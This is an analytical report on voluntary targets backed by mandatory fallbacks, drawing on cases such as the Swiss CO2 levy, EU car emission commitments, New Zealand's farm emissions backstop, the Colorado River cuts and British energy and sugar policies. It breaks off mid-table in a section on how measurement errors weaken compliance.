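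It is less clear that crowding out transfers to companies. A company that does only what is profitable has no goodwill for a threat to destroy. But people run companies, and the executives Fehr and List studied reacted to threats much as students did. Those executives were deciding for themselves, however, without a board, shareholders or colleagues who might overrule them if they took offence. Resentment could matter more among the employees who do the work, especially if they took it on out of conviction and now have to document it for a regulator. The experiments on trust suggest that the risk is lowest when the target seems fair and the fallback clearly serves the public.

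The farm experiment suggests a more practical danger for industries where some companies already do more than others. A modest compulsory minimum may lead the best performers to cut their voluntary work while requiring little of the rest, though a demanding minimum can raise the total even if voluntary work falls. Companies might respond less strongly than the farmers, who were dividing a gift of tokens, but they have a similar reason to cut back, since a firm that must spend money on compliance has less left for anything extra.

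The German surveys are weak evidence of how companies would behave, because respondents were judging limits on their own bodies, phones and movements. A rule for a few large firms might have much more public support. The surveys are more useful for judging whether a legislature would dare to impose a fallback on citizens.

Laboratory participants also had fewer options than companies do. At Cornell they could meet the target or pay the tax, but they could not lobby to weaken the tax, dispute the measurements, delay the deadline in court or move their farm to another river.

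## Case histories of fallbacks that were used, delayed or dropped

Outside the laboratory, people who face a mandatory fallback can try to postpone, weaken or repeal it. Swiss fuel users, European carmakers, New Zealand farmers and the seven states on the Colorado River could all have avoided a compulsory measure by meeting a target or reaching an agreement. None did so on time, and the consequences differed greatly from case to case.

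### Switzerland's levy on heating fuels

The Swiss CO2 Act took effect in May 2000 and set a target of cutting CO2 emissions from fuel to 10 percent below their 1990 level by 2010. The Swiss government's guide *Das CO2-Gesetz und seine Umsetzung* lists separate targets of 15 percent for heating and industrial fuels and 8 percent for motor fuels. The government would first rely on existing policies and voluntary effort. If these were not enough, it would impose a levy of up to 210 francs per tonne of CO2, in 2004 at the earliest. When the government sent the bill to Parliament in 1997, it stressed that it would introduce the levy only once it could foresee that it would miss the targets.

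The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment calculates emissions from national energy statistics. According to its *CO2 statistics*, it corrects the heating figures for temperature and sunshine before comparing them with the levy's thresholds. Florida's water district similarly corrects for rain.

The Act obliged the government to introduce the levy if other measures fell short, but in practice the fallback was discretionary. The Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, decided whether a levy was needed and how high it should be, and parliament had to approve the rate.

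In March 2005 the Federal Council concluded that voluntary efforts would not be enough and chose a levy rate of 35 francs. Parliament argued about it for two years. According to the Swiss Parliament's official record, *CO2-Gesetz. Umsetzung*, opponents thought the levy pointless because oil and gas prices had already risen by several times as much. Associations of homeowners and small businesses proposed a voluntary surcharge instead, which the lower house narrowly rejected. A proposal to charge the levy only if heating oil became cheaper lost by 100 votes to 81. Members on the left complained that their opponents kept inventing new ways to delay the levy.

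The compromise of March 2007 lowered the starting rate to 12 francs. It also made the fallback automatic by tying the levy and its first two increases to published emissions figures. Three months later, the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment announced in *CO2 levy on heating fuels to be introduced as of January 2008* (2007) that the figure for 2006 was above the limit.

The Swiss Federal Council's *Ordinance of 30 November 2012 for the Reduction of CO2 Emissions* (2012) added further steps, some of which depended on how far emissions exceeded the target. The levy would rise to 72 francs if emissions in 2014 were between 76 and 78 percent of the 1990 level, and to 84 francs if they were above 78 percent.

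| Year tested | Limit (% of 1990 emissions) | Result | Levy that followed (francs per tonne) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 94 | 95.4 | 12 from 2008 |
| 2007 | 90 | Met | Still 12 in 2009 |
| 2008 | 86.5 | 88.8 | 36 from 2010 |
| 2012 | 79 | Missed | 60 from 2014 |
| 2014 | 76 | Missed, above 78 | 84 from 2016 |
| 2016 | 73 | Missed, but not above 76 | 96 from 2018 |
| 2020 | 67 | 69 | 120 from 2022 |

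Switzerland's CO2 levy rose on schedule every time the country missed a target. In June 2021 Swiss voters rejected a stricter CO2 Act. Année Politique Suisse's *Que faire après le refus par le corps électoral* describes how a parliamentary committee then kept new measures out of a stopgap bill to avoid another referendum. The levy still rose to 120 francs in January 2022, because the existing rules required no further vote.

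Fuel users could therefore expect the threat to be carried out, but they missed six of the seven targets. This was probably partly because the target was collective, so no household could prevent a levy increase by replacing its own oil boiler. The levy was also not much of a threat to many people, because the government returned most of the revenue in equal amounts to each resident. Anyone who used less fuel than average got back more than they paid.

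Larger firms had more reason to respond, because they could escape the levy by accepting a legally binding cap on their own emissions. By mid-2007, about 600 had already agreed to voluntary caps, which they could convert into binding ones. Like the Florida landowners, each firm could exempt itself individually. The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Fact Sheet on the Impact Assessment and Evaluation of the CO2 Levy* (2018) summarises a survey of about 4,000 companies, which found that the levy, and particularly its announcement, had prompted a range of reactions. Firms with high emissions signed far more agreements than others and took more steps to cut emissions. Firms with voluntary agreements did as much as those with binding ones, apparently because both kinds made firms look systematically for savings.

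The same fact sheet gives two estimates of the levy's effect from 2005 to 2015, 4.1 and 8.6 million tonnes of CO2. The lower estimate includes only immediate reactions to the price, while the higher one also includes long-term changes, such as investments people made because they expected the levy to rise. About 1.7 million tonnes of the higher estimate came from other programmes. The estimates come from two models that differ in too many ways for the gap between them to show how much the expectation of a higher levy contributed.

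In *Erfreuliche Beibehaltung der CO2-Abgabe auf bisherigem Niveau* (2008), the business federation economiesuisse objected that officials had credited the CO2 levy with a 7 percent fall in fuel consumption in 2007, before anyone had paid it. The federation attributed the fall to higher energy prices. Firms may have responded to the levy's announcement, but a sharp rise in oil prices is the simpler explanation for such a large drop in one year.

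### Why Swiss motorists never paid the levy

The same Act covered motor fuels, under the same cabinet and with the same threatened levy. The target was a cut of 8 percent, but in 2008 emissions from petrol and diesel were 14 percent above the 1990 level, according to Swissinfo's *Authorities set higher taxes on home fuel oil*. The government never imposed the levy on motor fuels.

The oil industry had offered a substitute called the "climate cent". From October 2005 the industry charged 1.5 rappen (hundredths of a franc) on each litre of petrol and diesel, half of what the levy, at its lowest rate, later added to a litre of heating oil. The charge raised about 100 million francs a year for a foundation run by business groups, the fuel industry and a motoring club. The foundation spent the money on projects in Switzerland and on emission credits from abroad.

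This arrangement replaced the original target. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Energy's *Die wichtigsten Fragen und Antworten zum Klimarappen*, the foundation had to deliver reductions of 1.8 million tonnes a year between 2008 and 2012. Up to 1.6 million of those tonnes could come from abroad, so the scheme could succeed even if Swiss motorists burned more fuel every year. The foundation had until June 2007 to prove to the government that it could deliver the reductions.

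In February 2008 the government found that the country would miss its overall target by half a million tonnes a year. The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Klimapolitik bis 2012* (2008) notes that the Act required a levy on motor fuels too if necessary. The Federal Council instead opened talks with the foundation about buying more reductions. A compulsory rule followed in 2013, but it was based on the industry's model. The International Energy Agency's *Emission compensation obligation for importers of fossil motor fuels* describes a duty on oil importers to offset between 5 and 40 percent of transport emissions, at no more than 5 rappen a litre.

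The Act's provisions for heating and motor fuels allow an unusually close comparison. Parliament tied the heating levy to a numerical threshold but left the motor fuel levy to the cabinet's discretion, and the cabinet chose not to impose it. However, parliament may have accepted a threshold only for heating because a petrol levy was already more unpopular.

### The European carmakers' promise

In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) promised that the new cars its members sold in the European Union would collectively average no more than 140 g of CO2 per km by 2008. This meant a 25 percent cut from the 1995 average, which DieselNet's *EU* page on the agreement gives as 186 g. Japanese and Korean manufacturers promised to meet the same target collectively by 2009.

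The European Commission welcomed the target as clearly quantified. It based the target on the official laboratory test, which later proved a poor measure of emissions on the road. The Commission published the results every year.

The agreement included no law that would take effect automatically if carmakers missed the target. Carmakers wanted to avoid EU legislation, as IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005) reported, but the Commission would first have to draft it, and the member states and the European Parliament would have to pass it.

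By 2003 average CO2 emissions from new cars had fallen by almost 12 percent in eight years, leaving 13 percentage points for the last five. In November 2006, two years before the deadline, the Commission confirmed that it would propose a law, and ACEA immediately objected, according to IEMA's *Carmakers reject EU plan for CO2 emissions law* (2006). The average was still a little under 160 g/km in October 2007, when the European Parliament (2007) debated the matter. One speaker acknowledged that many members wanted to punish the carmakers but said they "have broken no laws". The average for 2008 was about 154 g/km. The European Commission (2010) concluded that its strategy had "only partly achieved" its objectives.

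The EU adopted a binding regulation in April 2009. According to a Swiss consultation paper published by Demokratis, it required an average of 130 g by 2015 and 95 g for 2020, set a separate target for each manufacturer and imposed a charge for exceeding it. This removed the free riding that a collective target allows.

But the law was also softer than the EU's earlier plans. The EU had wanted 120 g by 2012, but it gave carmakers, who had missed their promise, three more years to reach an easier target. The Commission now expected other measures to supply the last 10 g. The speaker in the 2007 debate called this "a political fudge". The campaign group Transport & Environment (2007) counted three postponements of the 120 g goal, originally set for 2005.

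Carmakers beat that target comfortably. The official average dropped to about 127 g in 2013 and just under 120 g in 2015. It fell by about 2.5 g a year between 1995 and 2008, and by nearly 5 g a year over the next seven years. The regulation probably explains part of the faster decline, as do high fuel prices, a recession that favoured small cars, national car taxes and a widening gap between test results and real driving. After 2015 the average rose slightly, to about 122 g in 2019, then dropped sharply in 2020, when the next target began to apply. Carmakers under a binding rule also seem to have timed their efforts to the deadline.

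### New Zealand's repealed backstop

About half of New Zealand's greenhouse gas emissions come from farming, mostly as methane from cattle and sheep. In 2019 the government, farm organisations and Māori groups formed a partnership called He Waka Eke Noa, roughly "we are all in this canoe together". It had to design a workable way for farmers to measure and pay for their emissions by 2025, but it did not have to cut emissions by a set amount. The Climate Change Commission, an independent adviser, reviewed its progress.

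Under the fallback already in law, agriculture would enter the national emissions trading scheme unless parliament adopted an alternative. Businesses in the scheme must surrender a permit for each tonne they emit. Meat and dairy processors and fertiliser companies would start paying on 1 January 2025. RNZ (2024), the public broadcaster, described the fallback as an incentive for farm groups to agree.

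The partnership delivered its recommendations for pricing emissions in May 2022. The government put forward a modified version, farmers protested, and no scheme was in place when the government lost the October 2023 election. The winning National Party had promised to keep farming out of the trading scheme. The policy statement in the New Zealand Parliament's *Climate Change Response (Emissions Trading Scheme Agricultural Obligations) Amendment Bill* cites that promise and the coalition agreements as grounds for repeal.

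The new government dissolved the partnership in June 2024 and set up another group to work on methane. Parliament passed the repeal on 21 November, less than six weeks before the first payments were due. The repeal also cancelled farmers' duty to report their emissions from 2026, according to the New Zealand Ministry for the Environment's *Agriculture removed from the Emissions Trading Scheme*. In the first debate on the bill, covered by RNZ (2024), an opposition member objected that it would end the reporting that processors had done since 2011. A future government that wanted to revive the fallback would have less data. In October 2025 the government ruled out a tax on farm methane and proposed a lower methane target.

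Farmers seem to have taken the threat seriously. In the same debate, Andrew Hoggard of the ACT party, a coalition partner, compared the backstop to a sword of Damocles that had hung over farming for six years. He cited projected falls of 8 percent in milk production and 19 percent in lamb. Mark Hooper, a board member of the lobby group Federated Farmers, told the NZ Herald that emissions trading did not suit short-lived gases such as methane. He thought the partnership had failed because reaching the legal methane targets would have required too high a price.

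Both men opposed the backstop, but it is plausible that farm groups feared it and still thought the alternative too expensive. The groups could also wait for an election instead of accepting either an agreement or the trading scheme. Once the opposition had promised repeal, an agreement was worth less to them, because it would protect them only from a fallback that might never apply.

### A 60-day deadline on the Colorado River

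The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people. In June 2022 its two main reservoirs, Lake Powell and Lake Mead, held 28 percent of their capacity, according to Touton's Senate testimony (2022). Camille Calimlim Touton ran the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency in charge of the river's big dams. She asked the seven states that share the river to save 2 to 4 million acre-feet of water in 2023. An acre-foot is the volume that covers an acre one foot deep, about 1,230 cubic metres.

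The Arizona Daily Star calculated that this was 14 to 28 percent of the whole basin's annual water use. Inkstain's *Touton on the Colorado River* (2022) pointed out that three of the states were already struggling to find the 500,000 acre-feet they had set as a goal the previous December. Voluntary savings in Lake Mead had totaled about 4.6 million acre-feet over the previous 15 years.

The Bureau could measure reservoir levels and deliveries reliably. But the upper end of its target was twice the lower end, and Touton did not divide the cuts among the states. The Denver Gazette's *Reclamation official tells Colorado River states to conserve* (2022) reported that the trigger was failing to agree within 60 days. Touton warned that the Bureau could act unilaterally but did not specify which cuts it would make. A memo from the Salton Sea Authority (2022), a local body in southern California,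 put the deadline at 16 August. The Authority's staff understood that the Bureau might want as much as 1 million acre-feet from their region alone.

By 16 August the states had not reached an agreement, and the federal government did not impose the discretionary cuts it had threatened. It announced only the cuts that existing rules automatically required at the forecast level of Lake Mead, a total of about 720,000 acre-feet for Arizona, Nevada and Mexico. The same day, President Biden signed a law with $4 billion for drought relief, much of which could pay users to leave water in the river.

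The states missed another federal deadline in January 2023, when six of them backed one plan and California backed another. In April the government published specific options for imposing cuts. Heavy snow had eased the emergency by the time Arizona, California and Nevada made an offer six weeks later. They would save 3 million acre-feet by the end of 2026, with federal money paying for 2.3 million of it. That was less than 1 million a year, compared with the 2 to 4 million that Touton had wanted for 2023 alone.

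The Colorado River states kept missing deadlines after the federal government failed to carry out its threat to impose cuts, including one in November 2025 for a plan to share the river after 2026. The government's failure to act may have made its later threats less believable. But the states had also missed the first deadline, so the later failures may only show how hard the dispute was. The states reached a deal in 2023 soon after the government published options for imposing cuts, which suggests that the vagueness of the original threat was part of the problem. When nobody knows who will bear an imposed cut, each state can hope that it will fall mainly on the others. The published options made that harder to believe, although federal money and a snowy winter also made agreement easier.

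### Who could still stop the fallback

| Case | Decisions still needed after a miss | Who could stop or repeal the fallback | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss heating fuels, to 2007 | Whether to impose a levy, and at what rate | Cabinet or parliament | Levy four years after the earliest date |
| Swiss heating fuels, from 2007 | None | Parliament or a referendum | Levy or increase after all six misses |
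| Swiss motor fuels | Whether to impose a levy, and at what rate | Cabinet or parliament | No levy; offset duty from 2013 |
| European cars | The entire law | Commission, member states or European Parliament | Law in 2009, with a 130 g target for 2015 |
| New Zealand farms | None | Parliament | Repeal before the first payment |
| Colorado River | Which cuts to make, and where | Federal government | No imposed cuts of the threatened size; paid savings after nine months |

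Switzerland and New Zealand both had automatic fallbacks, but only the Swiss one survived, possibly partly because of timing. The Swiss levy began nine months after parliament settled its terms, and at only 12 francs. New Zealand passed its backstop in 2020 for payments due in 2025, with two elections in between. Switzerland also returned most of the money to the public, which gave many people a reason to keep the levy, while the cost in New Zealand would have fallen on one well-organised industry.

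Two countries are too few to test these explanations, and the four cases can't show how often such threats succeed. The cases are well documented because something went wrong. If an industry meets its target quietly, the fallback never applies and leaves few records, so a selection of famous cases will make voluntary targets look less successful than they are. It is also impossible to observe what the Swiss or the carmakers would have done without a threat.

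### What the delays cost

In 2005 Swiss officials expected an immediate levy of 35 francs to cut emissions in 2010 by 0.7 million tonnes. By February 2008 they expected only 0.4 million from the late, staged version. Delays and changes to a tax incentive for efficient cars took another 0.2 million tonnes off the expected cut. These are forecasts, but the officials had no obvious reason to exaggerate their own government's shortfall.

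The average new car in 2008 emitted about 14 g of CO2 per km more than the carmakers had promised. If Europeans bought 14 million new cars that year and drove each of them 12,000 km a year, the excess came to about 2.4 million tonnes a year for as long as those cars stayed on the road. This rough estimate counts only one year's cars and takes the laboratory figures at face value. It also uses the carmakers' promise as the baseline, and a law passed in 1998 might have set a weaker target.

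Delay can also save money if the problem shrinks or better technology arrives. The Colorado River states benefited from one snowy winter, which they could not have counted on. New Zealand farmers may eventually get cheap ways to reduce methane from cattle. But Jo Luxton, the opposition's agriculture spokesperson, argued in RNZ's *Agriculture ETS delay* (2024) that waiting would make the eventual cuts more expensive and that exporters could lose access to foreign markets.

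### Whether the voluntary stage eased the way for a rule

The carmakers' agreement probably made the later law easier to pass. It gave the EU a common indicator, years of published results and proof that carmakers had missed their target, so they could hardly argue that they needed more time to prove themselves. The European Commission (2007) used the history of the voluntary commitments to help justify its proposed regulation, which took about 16 months to pass. But the EU had waited ten years by then, and the law still gave carmakers an easier target.

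In Switzerland, voluntary arrangements repeatedly served as the model for compulsory ones. Firms turned voluntary caps into binding commitments, and the climate cent became an offset duty. In 2002, car importers promised to cut the fuel consumption of new cars from 8.4 to 6.4 litres per 100 km by 2008, and the government later proposed replacing that promise with binding emission rules. Rules modelled on voluntary arrangements are easier to pass because companies already know how to comply, but for the same reason they may require little more than companies were already prepared to do.

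New Zealand's partnership also spent years working out how a price on farm emissions would operate. This work made the likely costs clearer, and opponents of pricing used the estimates in parliament to argue for repeal. A voluntary stage gives an industry time to organise against a rule as well as prepare for it. In Europe, carmakers had made a promise of their own, and the yearly results showed that they were falling behind on it. New Zealand farmers had not promised any particular cut in emissions, so the government could not point to a broken promise when it asked them to accept a price.

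## Statistical comparisons of targets with taxes and rules

To estimate what firms would have done without a fallback, researchers can compare firms or products that faced different rules at the same time.

The share of firms that meet their targets is a poor measure of what a policy achieves, because almost all firms will meet an easy target. Firms also choose whether to take part, and this self-selection makes volunteers different from other firms. For example, a factory that already plans to replace its oldest furnace gives up nothing by promising to use less energy, so it is more likely to volunteer. Its energy use will fall whether or not the promise has any effect.

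### Britain's energy tax and its discount

In April 2001 Britain introduced the Climate Change Levy, a tax on business energy use that added about 15 percent to a typical firm's energy bill. Plants in some energy-intensive industries could cut the tax by 80 percent by signing a Climate Change Agreement, which set a target for their energy use or carbon emissions. As in Switzerland, the full levy was the mandatory fallback for firms that didn't accept a target.

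*The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing* (Martin, de Preux and Wagner, 2014) cites official assessments that found 88 percent of sites compliant in the first two-year period, 98 percent in the second and 99 percent in the third. In 2002 the industries reported savings of 4.5 million tonnes of carbon a year, compared with a 2010 target of 2.5 million. The savings exceeded that target even without the steel industry, whose output had slumped.

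Several features of the agreements made this easier than it looks:

- Each industry chose its own baseline year. More than two-thirds chose a year before 2000, so they could count savings they had made before the policy existed.
- The targets asked for an 11 percent gain in energy efficiency between 2000 and 2010. The British government expected a gain of 4.8 percent without them, but a European Commission forecast put it at 9.5 percent.
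- A site that missed its target kept the discount if its industry as a whole met the collective target. About 250 sites benefited from this in 2004.
- A site could also make up a shortfall by buying emission allowances, which cost less than the full levy on the same amount of carbon.

To estimate the effect of the tax rate, Martin and colleagues compared plants that had agreements with plants that paid the full levy. A direct comparison would have been misleading because the plants that signed were older, larger and more energy-intensive, and those that expected to use less energy had the most reason to sign. The researchers therefore used an *instrument*, something that affects the tax rate a plant pays but should not otherwise affect its energy use.

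The instrument was eligibility for an agreement, which depended on an older pollution law rather than on a plant's energy use. Making glass containers causes pollution that the law covered, so those plants could get the discount. Recycling glass containers also takes a lot of energy but pollutes less, so recyclers had to pay the full levy. Plants with similar energy needs therefore paid different rates for reasons unrelated to their plans for saving energy. Energy use had followed similar trends at eligible and ineligible plants before the levy, which makes the comparison more credible.

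The researchers used a European pollution register to identify eligible plants. After the levy began, electricity use at plants off the register fell by about 7 percent relative to plants on it. But being off the register raised a plant's chance of paying the full rate by only about 33 percentage points, so the estimated effect on a plant whose tax rate changed is about three times as large.

The table compares paying the full levy with having an agreement, for the years up to 2004. The intervals, calculated from the paper's standard errors, show roughly which effects are compatible with the data.

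| Outcome | Estimated effect of the full levy | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Energy spending as a share of output | −17% | −27% to −4% |
| Electricity use | −20% | −36% to −1% |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | −8% | −24% to +11% |
| Jobs | +9% | −2% to +21% |

The full levy reduced energy intensity and electricity use more than a discounted levy combined with a target, so the targets were too weak to make up for the discount. The targets may still have had some effect, but the study can't isolate it because it includes no plants that had the discount without a target.

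Earlier evaluations disagreed about the agreements' effect. A government-commissioned simulation concluded that the industries would have met their targets without them. Other researchers argued that the agreements had saved more carbon than a full levy would have, because they drew managers' attention to cheap ways of saving energy. That argument relied on official savings figures, which may have looked large only because officials had forecast so little improvement without the policy. Martin and colleagues' results are evidence against the argument, although the interval for electricity is wide, so the full levy's advantage could be small.

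The discount was meant to protect energy-intensive firms from foreign competition and cost the government about £366 million in 2003. Martin and colleagues found no evidence that paying the full levy reduced employment or caused plants to close, though their tests could have missed small effects.

The threat of the full levy was credible because thousands of firms were already paying it. The scheme was weak because its targets were easy and its trigger spared many sites that missed them. In Segerson and Miceli's bargaining model, firms would accept a much stricter target to save 80 percent of a tax. Martin and colleagues suggest that the government may have held back from demanding one because it feared harming exporters and didn't know what savings would cost each firm.

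### Two British policies on sugar

Britain's voluntary sugar programme asked food companies to cut sugar by 20 percent between 2015 and 2020 in the products that contribute most to children's sugar intake. No particular tax or rule would follow if they missed the target.

The government announced a levy on soft drinks in 2016 and introduced it in April 2018. At the original rates, producers paid nothing on drinks with less than 5 grams of sugar per 100 ml, 18 pence a litre on drinks with at least 5 grams, and 24 pence a litre on drinks with 8 grams or more. Each producer could therefore avoid the levy by changing its own recipes, whatever its competitors did, and had two years to do so before the first payment.

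Milk-based drinks were exempt from the levy, but their makers were warned that it would apply to them in future unless they met their sugar target, according to *Calls for government action as sugar reduction target missed* by Sustain, a British alliance that campaigns on food. These drinks are the closest match here to a voluntary target backed by a mandatory fallback.

The government's final assessment is the Office for Health Improvement and Disparities' *Sugar reduction and reformulation progress report 2015 to 2020*. Average sugar in food from shops fell by 3.5 percent, according to *NEW Report*, a summary by the campaign group Action on Sugar. Hughes's *Sugar farce exposes reformulation folly* gives a fall of 0.2 percent for cafés, restaurants and other places to eat out. Sugar in soft drinks covered by the levy fell by about 46 percent.

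| Products | What would follow a miss | Target | Change in average sugar content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food from shops | Nothing specific | −20% by 2020 | −3.5% (2015–2020) |
| Food eaten out | Nothing specific | −20% by 2020 | −0.2% (2017–2020) |
| Packaged milk drinks | Possible extension of the levy | −20% by 2021 | −24% |
| Powders, syrups and pods for milk drinks | Possible extension of the levy | −20% by 2021 | −34% |
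| Soft drinks covered by the levy | The levy | Below 5 g per 100 ml to pay nothing | −46% (2015–2020) |

The pattern fits the idea that a specific fallback raises compliance, but the study design is weak. These are before-and-after figures without a comparison group, so they include any change that would have happened anyway. They also weight each product by its sales, so the average falls when shoppers switch to low-sugar drinks, even if no company changes a recipe.

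Differences between the products also limit the comparison. A drinks company can replace sugar with water and a sweetener, and many already sold diet versions. In chocolate and biscuits, sugar provides much of the bulk and texture, so a company needs another ingredient to do the same. Some foods were easier to change, and sugar fell by 13.5 percent in yogurts and 14.9 percent in breakfast cereals. But The Grocer, a trade magazine, reported that no food category achieved a 20 percent reduction.

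Comparing milk drinks with soft drinks avoids some of this problem, since both are drinks. Sugar fell substantially in both groups, although only soft drinks faced a levy already in law. This suggests that a specific warning of a levy can work before anyone has to pay it, but two product groups are too few to separate the effect of the warning from the effect of how easy the recipes were to change.

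A lower average per 100 grams also doesn't mean that people ate less sugar. Sustain notes that the total sugar sold in the shop products rose by 7.1 percent over the programme, and by 26.9 percent in chocolate and sweets. Shoppers stocked up during the 2020 lockdown, but the total was already rising in 2019.

### Measuring the threat itself

Neither British comparison measures how much of a threat each firm faced. Two American studies attempt this with data on individual firms and plants.

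In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme. It asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from their 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Companies that missed these targets faced no penalty. The EPA invited 10,167 firms and 1,294 joined. Between 1990 and 1996, the participants' releases fell by 59 percent and other firms' releases by 43 percent.

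Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, studied about 325 manufacturers. They measured the threat mainly by how much attention each firm was already getting from regulators. For 1989 and 1990, they counted clean-air inspections and noted whether the firm faced an enforcement action, such as a notice of violation. They also counted the toxic waste sites for which the firm might have to pay. They measured the threat of new laws by the share of residents who belonged to the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, in the states where the firm had plants.

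Participants and other firms were very different before the programme began. The average participant had about 34,000 employees, compared with 5,000 for other firms. Among participants, 42 percent had recently faced an enforcement action, compared with 10 percent of the others. About half the sample joined. After allowing for size, industry and other differences, Innes and Sam estimate that a recent enforcement action raised a firm's chance of joining by 12 percentage points. Firms in states with more Sierra Club members were also more likely to join.

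To estimate the effect on pollution, Innes and Sam first modelled each firm's decision to join. They then used the result to correct for unobserved traits that might make a firm both more likely to join and more likely to cut pollution. They conclude that participation reduced pollution and that regulators rewarded participants with lighter scrutiny, although the EPA had said joining would not affect enforcement. Regulators inspected 32 percent of participants' plants in an average year before the programme and 30 percent afterwards. For other firms' plants, the figure rose from 25 to 28 percent.

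This threat differs from a mandatory fallback because inspectors were already at work and no new rule would follow a missed target. The reward also seems to have come from joining, so a firm that wanted fewer inspections had a reason to sign up but less reason to keep cutting afterward.

Whether the programme reduced pollution remains disputed. Innes and Sam note that Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon found significant reductions in 1999. They add that Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna argued in 2007 that the effect disappears after allowing for changes over time that affected all firms. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) used data on individual plants and again found that participation had not lowered emissions. Other later research attributes large cuts to participants, even in chemicals that the programme didn't cover.

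Releases were already falling before the programme started, which makes its effect harder to estimate. In Innes and Sam's sample, firms that later stayed out cut their releases by about 36 percent between 1988 and 1990, while future participants cut theirs by 19 percent. Participants may therefore have had more easy cuts left to make. Innes and Sam also allowed for changes over time and still found an effect, so that adjustment alone doesn't explain the disagreement.

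### A rule that never reached the metal finishers

Metal finishers clean, plate and polish metal parts, mostly in small workshops. In 1995 the EPA proposed a rule on wastewater from metalworking, and in 2001 it proposed a stricter version. Meanwhile, metal finishers could join a voluntary programme that ran until 2002, with goals such as halving the metals they released to air and water. In 2003 the EPA exempted them from the final rule because its analysis showed that the rule would close half of the independent workshops.

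*Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2009) covers 199 plants, 65 of which joined the programme. It measures the threat of regulation by the share of a plant's toxic air emissions that came from chemicals in the proposed rule, so the measured threat was greatest for plants that emitted only those chemicals. The paper uses air emissions, although the rule concerned water, because most plants reported no toxic releases to water and the same processes often pollute air and water.

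Between 1995 and 2003, average emissions fell by 7 percent among participants and 56 percent among other plants. A few very large polluters outside the programme account for much of this gap. Raw figures can mislead in either direction, since they made volunteers look better than other firms in the 33/50 programme but far worse in this one.

Brouhle and colleagues corrected for self-selection by using each plant's predicted chance of joining instead of its actual choice. Over the whole period, the programme had no clear effect. Up to 2000, participants cut emissions less than other plants on one of two measures. After that, when the threatened rule had become stricter, they cut more on both. Brouhle and colleagues suggest that participants may have been trying to prevent the rule. New technical advice from the programme could also explain the late improvement.

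Plants that reduced the share of their emissions that came from chemicals covered by the proposed rule also made bigger cuts in total emissions, whether or not they had joined the voluntary program. Brouhle and colleagues interpret this as a response to the threat of regulation.

However, the measure is partly circular. Suppose a plant emits 100 pounds of chemicals covered by the rule and 100 pounds of others, and halves its emissions of the covered chemicals only because a new solvent is cheaper. The covered share falls from 50 to 33 percent, and total emissions fall by a quarter. The data would then link the threat to lower emissions even if the plant's owner had never heard of the rule. It would be better to test whether plants that started with a larger share later made bigger cuts. Brouhle and colleagues used the starting share only to explain who joined. They found a clear link in a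 smaller sample of 166 plants but not in the full sample.

### Do threats raise compliance?

The American studies give better evidence that regulatory pressure makes firms join voluntary programmes than that it makes them pollute less. But programmes with little pressure have a poor record. Brouhle and colleagues cite research on two federal climate programmes. Electricity companies that joined one did no better than those that stayed out, and members of the other used less fuel only in its first years. It is therefore plausible that threats raise compliance, but none of these studies compares the same target with and without a threat.

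These comparisons also can't settle whether threats crowd out voluntary effort. None finds that a threat lowered effort on average, but none measures the effect separately for firms that would have acted without a threat.

Under the British energy agreements, plants that accepted targets in return for a discounted levy saved less energy than they would have under the full levy. Martin and colleagues roughly estimate that a levy without discounts would have reduced manufacturers' electricity use by at least 13 percent.

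## How compliance is measured, and how measures mislead

A firm gains by meeting a voluntary target only if doing so lowers its chance of facing the mandatory fallback. In the Cornell experiment and most of the models, the regulator knew for certain whether the polluters had met the target. Real indicators contain errors, and firms can cause some of them.

### How errors weaken a threat

Suppose a firm that misses the target sets off the trigger with probability q0, and a firm that complies sets it off by mistake with probability q1. The government then imposes the fallback with probability p, which costs the firm L. Credibility is now q0 × p.

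A firm that ignores the target expects to lose q0pL. A firm that meets it pays the cost of compliance, C, and still expects to lose q1pL. Compliance is worthwhile if C + q1pL ≤ q0pL, which means

C ≤ (q0 − q1)pL.

The table uses invented figures, with L = 100 and p = 0.5.

| Chance that a miss sets off the trigger (q0) | Chance that compliance sets it off (q1) | Most the firm would spend to comply |
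|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If compliance costs 40, the firm complies under perfect measurement but not when q0 is 0.8 and q1 is 0.2, even though the penalty and the government's resolve are the same. False alarms weaken the incentive to comply as much as overlooked misses do. The government could restore the original incentive by raising L to about 167, but a compliant firm's expected loss from false alarms would then rise from 10 to about 17.

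A well-designed trigger can make up for some of the error. In the Everglades area, farms performing exactly to standard exceed their target load in about half of all years. Suppose careless farms would exceed it in 80 percent of years. Under a one-year test, the two groups' failure rates differ by 30 percentage points. If failing requires three overshoots in a row, careless farms would fail 51 percent of the time and the others 12.5 percent, a difference of about 39 points. The longer test gives farms a stronger incentive to meet the standard, but it takes three years to produce a result.

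Firms can also create measurement errors on purpose. Suppose meeting the target costs a firm 40 and the mandatory fallback costs it 50. For 5, the firm can make its results look good enough, with a 20 percent chance that someone notices and triggers the fallback. The expected cost of cheating is then 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 15. Meeting the target is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 70 percent, or if the fallback costs more than 175.

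### Cars that improved mostly in the laboratory

The European carmakers' voluntary commitment and the law that replaced it both relied on an official laboratory test, in which a car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. Such tests are easy to repeat, so random error is small, but the official figures were too low and the bias grew over time.

Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, measured the gap between official and on-road emissions for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. They collected fuel records for about 1.3 million cars in eight countries from drivers' websites, company fuel cards and motoring magazines. On-road emissions exceeded official ones by about 8 percent for new cars in 2001 and by 39 percent in 2017. Results vary widely between drivers, but averages over thousands of cars are stable, and the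 gap grew in all 15 datasets.

They also estimated average road emissions for the whole EU, using the gap that German drivers reported on a fuel-tracking website.

| Period | Official average (g of CO2 per km) | Estimated road average (g of CO2 per km) |
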